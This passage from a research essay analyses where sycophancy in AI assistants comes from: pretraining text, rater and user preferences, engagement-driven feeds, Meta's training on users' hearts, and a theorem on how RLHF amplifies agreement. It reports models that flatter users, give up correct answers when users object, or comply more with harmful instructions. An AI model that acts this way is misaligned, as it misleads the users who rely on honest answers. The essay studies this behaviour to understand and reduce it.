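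Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Those from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced the pattern with a new one. The directions did change, and the earliest usable vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Of the four traits studied, sycophancy's direction changed least. SFT did not weaken the effect of the sycophancy vector, but DPO did, which is a second case of preference training working against sycophancy. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in another open model, Apertus-8B.

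This result means that later training that favored agreement would only need to make an existing pattern more common, which presumably takes less data than creating sycophancy from nothing. It doesn't measure how sycophantic a model tends to be by default, since a model that researchers can steer toward sycophancy may seldom show it without steering.

### What raters prefer

The standard account of how post-training creates sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested five assistants in 2023 and found all of them sycophantic. They also found that in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

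But agreeing with the user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tried to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. They had a language model grade 41,783 examples from three preference datasets on whether the user's claim was sound and how strongly each answer endorsed it. Their main measure is how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

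| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the requests | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When people preferred the more agreeable answer, the user had often said something true. These results show raters rewarding flattery much less than is commonly assumed. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because people there far more often favored answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims. Its voters are real users, so they resemble people who press a thumbs-up button more than paid annotators do. But the three projects also asked for different kinds of judgment about different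 conversations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who is judging.

Shapira and colleagues have shown formally that training against a reward model can amplify a bias in the preference data, so even a weak preference for sycophancy can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even rewarding a model for endorsing true claims might teach it to endorse claims in general.

In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. Scoring instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a developer could make an assistant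 more sycophantic by telling an AI judge to reward kindness, without any data on human reactions.

### What users prefer

People who talk to chatbots about their own lives show a clearer preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often models agree with users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

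The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic answer to an invented dilemma. In the second, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or non-sycophantic. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

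Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of people inclined to return was 13% higher for the sycophantic AI. According to Stanford University (2026), participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions objective at the same rate.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a separate set of experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for their validation. If that holds generally, tuning a system to please people would encourage validation more than slanted argument.

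Hall and Hart reported a similar preference in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to Lee's Korean article about the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behavior. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies.

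The default model had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement with the problem. This suggests that the ordinary product already leans toward validation, but the experiment could not show which part of its training was responsible. The experiment also covered only one conversation on one subject. Over several months, people might come to like a chatbot that argues with them, or they might stop using it.

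### The rival explanation

These findings could explain sycophancy without feeds, clicks or thumbs-up ratings. A base model learns from ordinary text to give weight to other people's claims, and it learns what a flatterer sounds like. SFT then turns it into an accommodating conversational partner that backs down when challenged. Raters slightly prefer agreeable answers, and optimization can enlarge that preference. The product then adds more sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. If this explanation is complete, $M$ and $M'$ flatter people equally often and nothing has been inherited.

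Open models are the best evidence that sycophancy can arise without optimizing for engagement. The published training recipes for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 use supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No stage rewards clicks, reactions or return visits, yet both models give up correct answers when a user objects. The evidence is weaker because some training examples came from commercial chatbots whose training is undisclosed, so effects of engagement data could have reached the open models through those examples.

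The rival explanation accounts better for the presence of sycophancy than for sudden changes in its amount. People's preference for agreement presumably did not suddenly increase in April 2025, yet GPT-4o became noticeably more flattering after a single update. The update must have given this preference more influence over the model or removed a restraint on it.

Both explanations also assume that people like agreement. If they didn't, thumbs-up data would not favor it, and tuning a chatbot for return visits would not make it more agreeable. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Hall and Hart therefore support the inheritance hypothesis as much as its rival. The dispute is over whether that preference reached the model through the judgments of paid raters or through the measured behavior of users. Training the same model with and without the users' reactions could settle this, but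 more precise studies of human taste won't.

It is also a weakness to treat the base model as a neutral starting point, because feeds have already influenced the web text in its corpus. Some of the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models could come from engagement optimization. The early appearance of persona vectors doesn't rule this out, because even a small sample of a web corpus contains posts written to win likes. Most of the deference probably comes from older kinds of writing, such as letters, plays and novels, which contain a lot of flattery. But every base model in these studies learned from the modern web, so the studies can't show how much comes from engagement optimization.

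How much this matters depends on how the tendencies are passed on. To test thumbs-up labels or a reused reward model, developers can train both comparison models from the same base model, so whatever it absorbed from the web will largely cancel out. This doesn't work for testing web text, because using an ordinary base model as the baseline would treat any sycophancy it had inherited from feeds as natural and so underestimate inheritance.

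## Engagement-shaped web text in pretraining data

Base models could have inherited some of their deference from feeds only if feed ranking changed what people write or what spreads, the changed text reached a training corpus, and training on it altered how a model treats people. The evidence is good for the first step, patchy for the second and very limited for the third.

### What a ranked feed promotes

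Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's feed over two weeks in February 2023. They had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set already reflects whom a person chose to follow, so the comparison shows what ranking added to that choice.

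Ranking mainly increased anger, by 0.47 standard deviations of the chronological tweets overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. Partisanship and hostility toward the other political side each rose by 0.24. Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking keeps people on the site longer.

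So the feed favored some kinds of writing, but flattery was hardly one of them. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person had said they wanted to see tweets like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. This is a rough simulation, since there were only twenty tweets to choose from, but ranking by what people say they want seems to produce more agreement and less fighting than ranking by what they do. That fits poorly with the expectation that clicks in particular breed sycophancy.

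A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests why the two differ. It found that X's feed amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' own values, especially Democrats'. It proposes that these users reply to posts they object to, and that their replies lead the algorithm to show them more such posts. X weights replies heavily, which is consistent with this explanation, but the audit leaves the causal test to future work.

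Ranking posts by engagement doesn't change a training corpus by itself. Ranking affects how many people see a post, but a web crawler collects the post regardless of how many people saw it. Extra copies of a popular post don't necessarily give it more weight in the corpus, since developers usually remove duplicates. Unless a developer filters by popularity, ranking can affect the corpus only by influencing what people write next.

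### What likes do to writing

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 Twitter users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

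When the likes and shares on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate adjusts for how often the user tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. Getting more feedback than the previous week's average also predicted more outrage the next day. The pattern for negative tweets in general was weaker, and it disappeared in the less political group, so a general rise in negativity does not explain the increase in outrage.

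An effect of 2–3% is small, but it was larger in users with shorter histories on the site, as one would expect if most of the learning happens early. Small daily changes across millions of writers could also add up to a noticeably different web. The main weakness is that a scandal can produce both more outrage and more likes for it. Brady and colleagues obtained similar results with models that allowed for unusual days, and reported two supporting experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter. Another experiment, in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, varied how often people received rewards, which affected how soon they posted again. That would change how much people write, though not necessarily their style.

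Even a chronological feed with a like button would reward outrage if readers liked outraged posts, so some of what these studies measured would exist without any engagement optimization. Ranking presumably strengthens the effect by giving those posts a larger audience, but neither study of likes shows by how much, and the audit of Twitter can't either. If people had already learned to write what the algorithm promotes, the tweets in the chronological feed would be angrier too, and, as Milli and colleagues point out, comparing the two feeds would understate the long-term effect.

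Partisan anger on the web could conceivably teach an assistant to be sycophantic. Brady and colleagues also found that people match their outrage to the norms of their network, over and above their own preferences. Posts that win approval in a community tend to share its opinions, so in a corpus full of such posts, many writers would be telling an audience what it already believes. A model that predicts this text well might learn to infer the audience's opinions from the context and write accordingly, and in a chat the audience is the user. This is a conjecture, but it is the most plausible account of how this could happen.

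### How popularity enters a corpus

Developers have sometimes used votes to choose training text. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. The rule was a simple way to find pages that somebody had thought worth reading. Three karma is a low threshold, far below the score of a viral post. Users were voting on the link, and the text that entered the corpus was usually the linked article or blog post rather than the Reddit post itself.

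A later and more influential filter uses votes less directly. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens of web text and looked for the best way to select from them. After removing spam and duplicates, they trained a simple classifier, based on single words and word pairs, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then scored every remaining page with the classifier and kept the top 10%, which left 3.8 trillion tokens.

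This filter selects web pages whose wording resembles a chatbot's answer or an explanation that Reddit users voted up, regardless of how many likes the pages received. A furious post about a politician would presumably score badly even if many people had shared it. If the filter passes on anything from Reddit's votes, it is probably an emphasis on clear, patient explanation for beginners. It might also pass on some of the tone of the chatbot answers, which is a separate route of influence.

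Li and colleagues compared four sets of good examples by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the text selected with each. On their main measure of general ability, an average over 22 tasks where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their own set led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mixture like the one used for GPT-3 and 35.7 for Wikipedia examples. The lowest score, 34.7, came from OpenWebText2, an open imitation of GPT-2's Reddit-based corpus. This result gives developers little reason to return to selecting pages that resemble the ones Reddit users link to.

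The DataComp-LM filter has spread widely. Li and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC built on their benchmark or methods, and IBM applied the classifier itself to its GneissWeb corpus (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025, *GneissWeb*). *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the filter as widely used but reports that the text it selects is less varied than the web as a whole and contains too little about code. Models trained on that text therefore do worse at programming than models trained on a deliberately diverse selection. A filter that unintentionally reduces the amount of code could also change the mix of tones and attitudes in a corpus. But all three papers evaluate their filters mainly on knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, which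 would not detect a model that had become more eager to please.

Other filters probably reduce the amount of engagement-shaped text. FineWeb-Edu's developers cut a 15-trillion-token web corpus to the 1.3 trillion tokens that seemed most educational. Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM had a language model rate 600,000 pages for educational quality on a scale of 1 to 5. They then trained a classifier using the high-rated pages, along with textbooks and other material written by a model, as examples of good text. Posts that spread because they make people angry are unlikely to score well under either system. The IBM team kept about 10 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, so more ordinary web writing remains in its corpus than in FineWeb-Edu.

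### How sycophantic pretraining text is

If engagement had filled the web with flattery, training text from the web should look sycophantic by some measure. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide such a measure in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. For each of three open models, they used answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's stated opinion to derive a sycophancy direction in the model's activations. These directions are much like the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining. They then ran samples of each model's training data through the finished model and measured how far the activations leaned in that direction. A score of zero is the average for all the training text sampled.

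| Model | Pretraining text | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | −0.034 | +0.014 | +0.001 |

For Tülu 3, the pretraining figure comes from a substitute corpus because Meta has not released the data for the Llama base model that Tülu 3 is built on. In all three families, the web text scored lowest, and essentially none of it was among the most sycophantic 2.5% of the samples. A public collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes also scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data.

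These results are evidence against the web-text route, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. The direction comes from answers that agree with a user, and most web pages have no user to agree with. Format may also affect the scores, and Yang and colleagues subtracted the same average from every score, which cannot remove a difference between chat-formatted text and other text. A low average also doesn't rule out an influence from web text. Yang and colleagues blame SFT more than preference data partly because models are trained on far more of the former, but models are trained on far more pretraining text than either.

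The measurement is also a correlation. It shows what the text resembles, but someone would have to retrain the model on different text to find out how it would change.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) came closest to doing this with engagement in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They built two training sets from a million public Twitter posts. One contained popular posts of fewer than 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that had received no reactions. The control posts totaled only 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut the popular set to the same size.

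The researchers started with four models already trained as assistants: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 0.5B, and Qwen3 4B. They trained each model on next-token prediction for three passes over the tweets, then briefly on 5,000 instruction examples. Besides the two pure sets, they tried mixtures with 20%, 50% and 80% popular posts.

Training on the popular posts damaged the models' abilities. When asked to reason step by step through hard science questions, Llama 3 got 72.1% right after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the popular ones, often because it answered without reasoning at all. It also became more willing to follow harmful instructions. Its risk score on one test was 61.4 before this training, 68.0 after the control posts and 88.8 after the popular ones.

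To look for changes in disposition, Xing and colleagues used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes a situation and asks what the model would do. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that the model more often picks responses typical of the trait. These are the main results for Llama 3:

| Trait | Original model | After long, ignored posts (control) | After short, popular posts |
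|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

The jump in psychopathy is the most striking result, but it is misleading on its own because half of it also appeared after training on tweets that nobody had liked. That training raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7. The original model had been trained on the same 5,000 instructions, so the increase must have come from more tweets of any sort, or simply from more training on unedited text. The score also did not rise steadily with the share of popular posts. It was 39.3 at 20%, 29.4 at 50% and 74.1 at 80%.

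Agreeableness did fall steadily, from 75.3 in the control to 64.3, as the share of popular posts rose. A model that had inherited sycophancy should, if anything, choose kinder and more accommodating responses. Lower agreeableness doesn't rule out sycophancy, since a model can choose a cold response in an imagined scene and still flatter a user about their business plan. But the drop fits better with the audits' finding that angry posts do well in feeds, and the popular tweets were more negative in tone than the control tweets.

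The results for the other three models were less dramatic. Xing and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content rather than popularity. It separated tweets with clickbait wording, exaggerated claims or boasts about a perfect life from more thoughtful ones, which served as the control.

| Model | Psychopathy, control → popular | Agreeableness, control → popular | Agreeableness, control → clickbait |
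|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7 → 75.7 | 75.3 → 64.3 | 70.6 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3 → 1.1 | 84.7 → 82.0 | 84.3 → 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.4 → 12.2 | 75.1 → 72.8 | 75.9 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8 → 2.1 | 81.8 → 79.2 | 80.9 → 83.8 |

Only Llama 3 showed a large rise in psychopathy. Both kinds of tweet lowered Qwen3's psychopathy score from its original 21.5. Machiavellianism, the trait closest to manipulation, rose in two models after training on the popular tweets and fell in the other two.

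Agreeableness fell in all four models after training on the popular posts and rose in all four after training on the clickbait. Most of these shifts are only a few points, but the rise is what inherited sycophancy would predict. Writers often adopt a clickbait style to win attention, so the rise may be the paper's most relevant result for persuasive dispositions. It isn't evidence about engagement optimization as such, because a language model picked the clickbait tweets for how they read, and many of them may have attracted no attention.

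### Popularity, length and the choice of control

The popular posts were also short and the control posts were long, so either difference could explain the results. Xing and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3, testing each difference separately. Popularity lowered accuracy on step-by-step reasoning by 16.6 points, and shortness lowered it by 10.0. Shortness had the larger effect on the risk score for harmful instructions, which rose by 28.6 points with short posts compared with long ones and by 6.4 with popular posts compared with ignored ones. They did not report personality scores for these runs, so the fall in agreeableness could be due to either difference.

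The control is also unusual because it consists of long posts that everyone ignored. Nobody would build a corpus from such posts, and comparing two extremes exaggerates any difference. The researchers also tried a random sample of tweets, which better represents Twitter without selection for popularity. Fewer than 3% of the tweets in their collection passed the popularity threshold, yet random tweets raised the harmful-instruction score to 83.1, most of the way from the control's 68.0 to the popular set's 88.8. Long-text tests showed a similar pattern. Most of the damage seems to come from training on tweets, with a smaller amount added by selecting short, popular ones. This comparison also lacks personality scores.

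The training also differed from how developers normally build a model. A finished assistant was trained only on tweets, a little over a million tokens, and then given very light instruction tuning. Xing and colleagues showed that heavier tuning, with 50,000 instructions, still left Llama 3 well short of its original reasoning and safety scores. They did not report whether the personality changes persisted after the heavier tuning.

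They defend the design by arguing that companies do update existing models on selected or newly collected text, where there may be little else to dilute the social media posts. That is a fair point about such updates, since a company that refreshed an assistant on its own platform's most popular posts would come much closer to the study's conditions than one that trained a model from scratch on the whole web. For training from scratch, the paper gives only a rough indication of scale. By the researchers' own calculation, social and user-generated writing made up about 17% of The Pile, an older public corpus.

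TRAIT has limits too. Xing and colleagues argue that it is better than an ordinary questionnaire because models choose what to do in concrete situations rather than describe themselves. But it still only records which option a model picks, and no one in the test holds a mistaken belief, wants feedback on bad work or tries to end a conversation. The inheritance question is about how a model treats such people, which neither version of the experiment measured.

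### Changing one kind of text from the start

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They varied only the text about AI and gave their models full assistant training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Most of their pretraining text came from the DataComp-LM corpus, so all their models, including the baseline, had learned from text selected partly for its resemblance to popular Reddit explanations.

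Their result shows that a small share of a corpus can affect a model's behavior. The added stories about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training tokens, and they cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On a separate set of questions that no stories covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. Stories about misbehaving AI had much less effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they matched and leaving it at 40% on the others.

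This is weak evidence that 1% outrage or clickbait would have a comparable effect. The stories described AI systems facing choices like those in the test, with roughly 2,800 documents per question, and showed how an AI assistant behaves. A viral post only shows how a person wrote to an audience, and the model would have to carry that manner over to its own role as an assistant. Chang and colleagues found some transfer of this sort, but only after fine-tuning on purely persuasive text. A base model is also trained on plenty of dull, neutral and argumentative writing that it could imitate instead.

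Tice and colleagues also found that adding the stories only during the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, which makes the missing experiment cheaper. Researchers could take one partly trained base model and finish it twice, once with forum posts chosen for their votes and once with posts chosen at random from the same forums, matched for length and topic. They would then give both versions identical assistant training and count how often each praised bad work or gave way to a mistaken user. Since finishing a model this way would cost roughly a tenth as much as a full pretraining run, they could also afford to repeat the comparison with posts chosen for clickbait style, the one condition in which agreeableness rose.

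## Preference data made from users' reactions

Likes influence web text only indirectly, through what people learn to write, and that influence can be lost when the text is crawled, filtered for quality and mixed with trillions of tokens of other text. When a company trains a chatbot on its own users' reactions, the likes themselves become the training signal. Meta has described this kind of training in unusual detail, and OpenAI had to withdraw a model trained this way.

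### From a heart to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta made preference data from users' reactions to Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted who would stay. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, since people who already enjoy a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often.

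Meta next trained a classifier, a small Llama 3 model, to output the probability that an answer would get a heart. For training data, it collected one million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label for whether the answer got a heart. A classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time on ordinary traffic, so the team increased the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

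These data differ from ordinary preference data because nobody compared two answers to the same message. The classifier can therefore succeed partly by recognizing which conversations attract hearts, whatever the assistant says in them. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a classifier on the rest. This classifier was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained in the standard way.

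Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart classifier's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts from live users. But the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering out such examples hardly helped, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

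Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant with three reward models: the heart classifier and two based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Meta varied only the weight on hearts, keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

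### What the hearts changed

Meta tested the three resulting versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with weight 0 | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

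In 100,000 messages, the version trained without hearts would receive about 100 hearts and the most strongly trained version about 128. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little, since adding a constant to every score would change them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56% of the time, which is a modest loss in a typical answer. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, so a small weight on hearts didn't avoid the problem.

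The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The assistant also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Users tend to give hearts as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training rewarded the farewell along with whatever had pleased the user before it.

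Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which complicates the idea that optimizing for engagement makes chatbots prolong conversations. Rewarding a chatbot for getting another message would presumably have the opposite effect. The habits a model learns depend on which user behavior the company measures and when users tend to do it.

The three versions differed only in the weight on users' reactions, so they are close to the twin models in the earlier thought experiment. They show that reactions can change how a real assistant addresses people who haven't asked for affection. Meta did not report how often each version praised bad work or accepted a false claim, so it is unclear how much sycophancy the hearts added. The classifier's weakness on facts suggests that hearts would do little to discourage either behavior.

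### The amplification theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model makes a model agree more with its users' mistakes. They begin with a known result about RLHF. If training finds the best possible trade-off between a high reward and staying near the starting model, the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

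$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) In this idealized picture, training only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give, according to their reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes the changes more extreme.

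Now let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem says that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\big(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. The right side is the covariance, over the starting model's answers, between agreeing and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Since $Z$ is always positive, agreement grows exactly when this covariance is positive. The equation follows from averaging $A$ over the trained model using the formula for $\pi$ and subtracting its average over the starting model, which leaves the definition of a covariance.

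When optimization is weak, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When optimization is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest, so agreement can increase even if its average reward is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10% score 2. Agreeing answers then average −0.7. With $\beta$ at 2, training reduces agreement. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the agreeing answers that score 2 get enough weight that training increases agreement, which a developer who checked only average scores would miss.

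The change also depends on the starting model. It is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's chance of agreeing, so if a model almost never accepts a particular mistake, training has little effect on how often it does.

The same logic applies to best-of-N selection, in which a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues tested the theory this way. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, agreeing answers had the higher average score. As they chose from more answers by an ordinary assistant, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, which fits the mixed effects of DPO in the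 open models.

They also traced the reward's bias to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer matter, and the bias depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning them. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine such matchups but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so the reward would favor correction even though agreement wins more than half the time overall. This part of the theory concerns paired comparisons, and Meta's hearts were not paired. The amplification theorem still covers hearts because it doesn't depend on where the reward came from.

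Real training only approximates the formula, because developers have limited data and stop before reaching the optimum. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) adds that such theory predicts training will average over types of user the model can't tell apart, but not what form the resulting behavior will take.

### A worked example

Suppose a model flatters its users 30% of the time before preference training. The main reward puts flattering answers 0.4 points behind honest ones. Users' reactions put them 1.0 point ahead, and the developer adds this second reward with a weight of $w$. With $\beta$ at 0.25, and assuming that all flattering answers score alike and all honest answers score alike, the probability $p$ of flattery after training satisfies

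$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times e^{\,(-0.4 + w)/0.25}$$

| Weight on reactions | Lead of flattery in the combined reward | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 8% |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 11% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 49% |

Training makes the model flatter less than it did at the start if users' reactions have a weight below 0.4, and more if the weight is above 0.4. Small changes near that point have large effects, which may be why a company can add users' reactions at a low weight, see nothing alarming, and then be surprised by a later version.

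A model can inherit flattery from users' reactions even when training does not amplify it. With a weight of 0.3, training reduces flattery from 30% to 22%, so Shapira and colleagues would say that nothing was amplified. But the same model trained without users' reactions would flatter only 8% of the time, so by the twin test the model trained with them has inherited 14 percentage points of flattery. A company that compared its assistant only before and after training would conclude that users' reactions had done no harm.

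Flattery can also gain the lead without any change in users' reactions. If the weight on reactions stays at 0.3 but the main reward weakens, so that it puts flattery 0.2 behind instead of 0.4, flattery's combined lead goes from −0.1 to +0.1 and flattery rises from 22% to 39%.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction, which is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

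$$\lambda^{*} = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the example with a weight of 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 and brings flattery back from 49% to 30%. With a weight of 0.3 it is zero. The correction is designed to prevent amplification, so it would leave those 14 inherited points untouched.

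The penalty also requires software that detects when an answer agrees with a false belief. That software will make mistakes, and training can reinforce the sycophantic answers it misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Which way users' ratings lean

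The example assumed that users' reactions favor flattery. That is plausible, because people in experiments like responses that agree with them, but a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat may mostly mean that the model's code worked.

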